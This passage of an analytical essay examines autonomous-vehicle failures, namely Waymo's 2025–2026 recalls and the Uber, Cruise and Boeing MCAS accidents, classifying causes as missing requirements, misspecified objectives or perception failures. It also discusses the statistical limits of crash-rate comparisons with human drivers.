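| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed but did not stop for flood water | missing requirement, or a bad trade-off |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | entered closed freeway lanes | misspecified objective, perception failure or both |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes again | unclear |
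| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | drove off when a police officer was hidden from view | missing requirement |

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

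The features had been in the software earlier without causing this problem, which began with a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the car sometimes wrongly judged that it was blocking the bus. The problem required both this error and the bad ranking, so a team that checked only the changed component could easily have missed it.

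Waymo's remedy stopped the software from ranking "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" above staying still for a school bus. This corrected the objective, which is why the table classes the recall as it does. If the software had used a rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed, engineers would have swapped the priority of two rules. It is unclear from the filing whether the ranking was hand-written or learned.

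Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after the company told the district about a fix. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents with Austin school buses from January 2026.

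On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

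Neither statement shows whether the software fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period after it had lasted almost a year. If 40 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in the 50 weeks after, the weekly rate would have fallen by 73 per cent even though most incidents came later. NHTSA wrote of "a large number of reported incidents" but did not publish the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo's period without citations includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera or a police officer being there.

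The later incidents may also have a different cause. The recall addressed cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too early. A car that never recognised the bus would need a different fix. NHTSA's inquiry includes finding the causes.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

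The car had noticed the water, so perception was not the main problem. Either the car was not required to stop, or it weighed stopping against something else, and Waymo did not explain which. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the next driver may hit the car from behind. If a planner assigned a penalty of 10 points to stopping and 1,000 to losing control in deep water, it would keep driving until it judged the chance of deep water to be above 1 per cent. It would also keep driving if its depth estimate or the penalty for losing control were slightly too low.

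As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. It applied these limits on the day of the incident, which shows how fast an operator that owns its fleet can act. The recall report did not include a final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to file an amended report.

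#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones both before and after a recall. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries to software that wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, did not recognise the zone, or both.

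The words "and/or" matter for the classification because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane has a perception failure, while one that recognises it but enters to avoid a lorry that has come too close in the open lane has a misspecified objective. The remedy addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and slowing the car when it detects a possible construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June according to the filing, though news reports put the return in July.

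*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new filings that cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. On 6 November Waymo had restricted where the cars could operate to make such events less likely, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The June software and the new restriction therefore did not prevent the entries on 9 November. Further restrictions followed on 10 and 11 November.

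Another self-driving car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cruisers that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A human driver would understand that police cars spread across all lanes mean "stay behind". The software may have had no such requirement, or may have treated the cruisers as slow traffic.

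On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rules the department had adopted in April allowed it to restrict freeway driving alone, so Waymo's city service could keep running. The department noted that the construction zone incidents had come after an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. When it filed its recall on 19 November, it had no software fix and relied on the suspension alone.

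#### An officer hidden from view

The other recall of 19 November stems from a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A crash report to NHTSA from Austin that month, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event. The report gives a speed of 8 mph and lists no injuries.

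The car had detected and correctly interpreted the signal. It lacked a rule that an instruction remains in force until somebody withdraws it, so this looks like a missing requirement. Fisher and colleagues had predicted such omissions, because licensing authorities assume that human drivers already know these rules. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash, and filed the recall afterwards.

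#### Streets blocked by stationary cars

None of the five recalls concerns a pure side effect, but such effects have occurred. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals, and Waymo cars blocked junctions. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the city's fire department had complained in 2023 about dozens of cases in which driverless vehicles interfered with emergency crews. A car that stops because it is unsure protects itself and the people near it, but it can delay an ambulance several streets away. The state dealt with this through permit rules, not recalls.

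### Uber, Cruise and Boeing

Accident investigators can demand design documents and question staff, so they often find out why a machine acted as it did. They reported several causes for each of three earlier cases.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. It could have stopped in less than 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The accident involved a missing requirement as well as this perception failure, because the designers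 had made no provision for pedestrians outside crossings.

The crash also involved a trade-off Uber had chosen. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, because the designers wanted to avoid needless hard stops after false alarms. Full braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from about 63 km/h to roughly 25 km/h. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene, but she was watching a programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

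On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h while trying to pull over. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to clear the lane after such a minor impact. An engineering consultancy later found that a camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not identify her as a person.

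The car's perception failed, and its software lacked a requirement to check that nobody was under the car before moving. The rule that caused the harm was meant to prevent a side effect, blocking traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened after the first stop. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they stay put after such collisions.

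Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the wings were close to a stall. It contained no learned component. The version that went into service relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and could act repeatedly. False readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crews tried to counter its commands, but both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

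MCAS had passed certification. In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. With the stick shaker and several warnings active at once, the real crews responded differently. The software met its requirements, but those requirements rested on a wrong assumption, which checking the code against them could not have revealed. The same was true of the spoilers at Warsaw.

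### Decisions that the 2016 categories leave out

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examine real incidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a response to the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They accept that the 2016 paper's vocabulary captures a range of the problems that arise in practice. But they argue that safety researchers usually understand an accident as an unexpected departure from the designers' intentions, and that explaining real failures requires a wider, socio-technical view that includes the people and organisations around the system.

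The three investigations support them. Uber intended the one-second delay and decided to put only one person in the car. Boeing decided which alarms to leave out of its tests. Someone who asks only whether the machine behaved as its designers intended will find that it partly did, and will miss the decisions that made the intention dangerous. The categories also don't cover a company giving a regulator an incomplete account, although this affects how soon anyone corrects the fault.

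But an investigator who reports only a poor safety culture does not tell engineers what to change. Waymo's school-bus filing is useful because it identifies the two considerations that were in the wrong order. A recall report that also included who approved the August release and which tests the release passed would satisfy Raji and Dobbe's concern.

### Care robots and traffic signals have almost no public record

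Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. No equivalent rule covers care robots in private homes, and Winfield and Studley pointed out that no agency in Britain is responsible for investigating accidents with them. Surgical robots are covered by a reporting duty, and *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) found 10,624 reports to the American FDA between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths. But surgeons steer those robots by hand, so the reports are little evidence about machines that choose their own actions.

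The lack of known accidents with care robots could mean that the robots are safe, that few are in use, or that nobody counts the accidents. Harm from the robot that keeps its user in the chair would be especially hard to find in any register, because a doctor would record weak legs or a fall and attribute it to age.

The record for learned traffic signal control is empty, mainly because so few systems have been deployed. Cities log when a conflict monitor switches a junction to flashing lights, but these logs are not collected nationally the way crash reports are. If a learned policy kept a side road waiting for ten minutes, drivers would complain and one might run the red light and crash, which the police would attribute to the driver.

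### Crash rates against human drivers

In September 2026, Waymo said its cars had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. In December 2025 it claimed 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians, according to BGR. If "serious" meant the same on both dates, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would have fallen from 9 to 5 per cent of the human rate.

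Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. Suppose the fleet had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. That is 95 per cent fewer, but a count of three is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be between 85 and 99 per cent, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

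A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) explains that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. Ars Technica concluded in 2025 that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the crashes Waymo reported. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries.

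#### Objections to the comparison

How safe a robotaxi fleet looks depends heavily on the human benchmark. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so analysts add an estimate of the missing ones. If police records show two injury crashes per million miles and analysts assume that a third of injury crashes go unreported, the benchmark becomes three. A fleet with 0.6 per million miles then has a rate 80 per cent lower than the corrected benchmark and 70 per cent lower than the uncorrected one. The comparison is also affected by the fact that robotaxis are newer than the average car and sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

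Crash statistics normally use the average driver as the benchmark. This is a lower standard than the UN regulation's competent and careful driver, which is harder to quantify. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The car may well have reacted faster than a person would, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school at the start of the day. Crash rates can't show whether that is true.

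A pooled rate also combines many versions of the software. The August 2025 release was in use for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles at two million miles a week. Good results from earlier versions provide little information about a fault introduced in this one.

#### Miles needed to show a fatality rate

American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. Under the earlier formula, T ≥ 3/λ, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the national one. Each death increases the distance needed, because the 3 in the formula rises to 4.74 after one death, 6.30 after two and 10.51 after five.

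| Deaths so far | Miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 395 million | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 525 million | 5 years |
| 5 | 876 million | 8.4 years |

At a constant two million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 240 million miles by the end of November 2026, and its fleet has grown in the meantime. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit him. Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault. The fleet has driven roughly the required distance if these deaths are left out, but counting them doubles that distance. The national rate includes deaths in crashes regardless of which vehicle was at fault, so leaving these two out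 would require a different benchmark.

The mileage needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. If they were only 20 per cent safer than average, a fleet would need about 12 billion miles, or 115 years at the same pace, for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. If they were 80 per cent safer, about 525 million miles would be enough. Philip Koopman, one of the engineers who examined the limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has long warned against making claims about fatalities based on too few miles. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner.

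If the company keeps updating the cars every few weeks, no single release will have a long enough record to support a statement about deaths. Any such statement therefore assumes that the newest version is at least as good as earlier ones, and the school-bus recall is a case where that was false for one kind of behaviour.

#### Dangerous driving without a crash

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, so a car that enters a closed lane, passes the workers and leaves without crashing slightly improves the rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These events appear in a recall report and in California's order, but not in a crash statistic. The same is true of the 12 citations for passing school buses.

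Eleven events without a collision are weak evidence of how dangerous such events are, since they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in as many as 24 per cent of cases. At two million miles a week, the 11 events amount to about one per million miles. The rate per freeway mile is higher, because the cars do much of their driving in cities. Crash statistics also omit experiences like that of a passenger whose taxi drove through a construction zone in May, who told CBS News that he and his fiancée had expected to die.

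The near-miss measures tested by the European Commission's researchers would not necessarily help either, because they use the distance and closing speed to the vehicle ahead, and a closed lane may be empty for a kilometre before the first worker. A regulator would need the number of rules broken per million miles by both self-driving cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

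### Is a fleet update an experiment on the public?

If an airline retrained its model every week, its fleet would be exploring even if each version were frozen. Waymo's updates raise the question of whether its fleet is doing the same. After an August 2025 software update, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. The company learned of this partly by monitoring the fleet and issued a fix in November, but incidents continued and NHTSA is now asking why. The freeway software followed the same course from May to November 2026. To people on the street, this looks much like trial and error, with schoolchildren and road workers exposed to the errors.

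Makers of cars, aircraft and medicines all learn from products in use, and ISO 21448 and the UN regulation both call for monitoring after release. A firm that stopped monitoring, or did not correct the problems it found, would be more dangerous. Releasing a product also differs in purpose from exploration. An exploring algorithm picks an action because its result is unknown, whereas Waymo validates a release and expects it to be safe.

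This reply is right about monitoring but does not cover the release itself. The public's exposure depends on what the firm could have found out beforehand. The 12 citations came over roughly 14 million miles, about one per 1.2 million. A cautious rollout to 100 of 3,000 cars would have covered about 65,000 miles a week, and would have needed more than a year to have a 95 per cent chance of a single citation. Small-scale general driving could not have revealed the fault quickly, but a test aimed at school buses might have. If the software failed in one of every 50 encounters with a stopped bus, 150 simulated or staged encounters would have exposed the fault with 95 per cent probability. The filing does not mention whether Waymo ran such tests on the August release.

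A correction can also repeat the original mistake. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency left the aircraft in service and reminded pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on new software. This interim measure relied on the same wrong assumption about pilots, and a second aircraft crashed four months later. Waymo's first response to the flood and the closed lanes was safer in this respect because it took the cars out of those situations instead of relying on them to perform better.

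EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo has said it favours discussing how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time. An American operator can currently install a new version on its whole fleet without showing it to anyone, and the recall report may follow weeks after the fix. On freeways, however, California requires Waymo to first provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, Waymo continues its freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.
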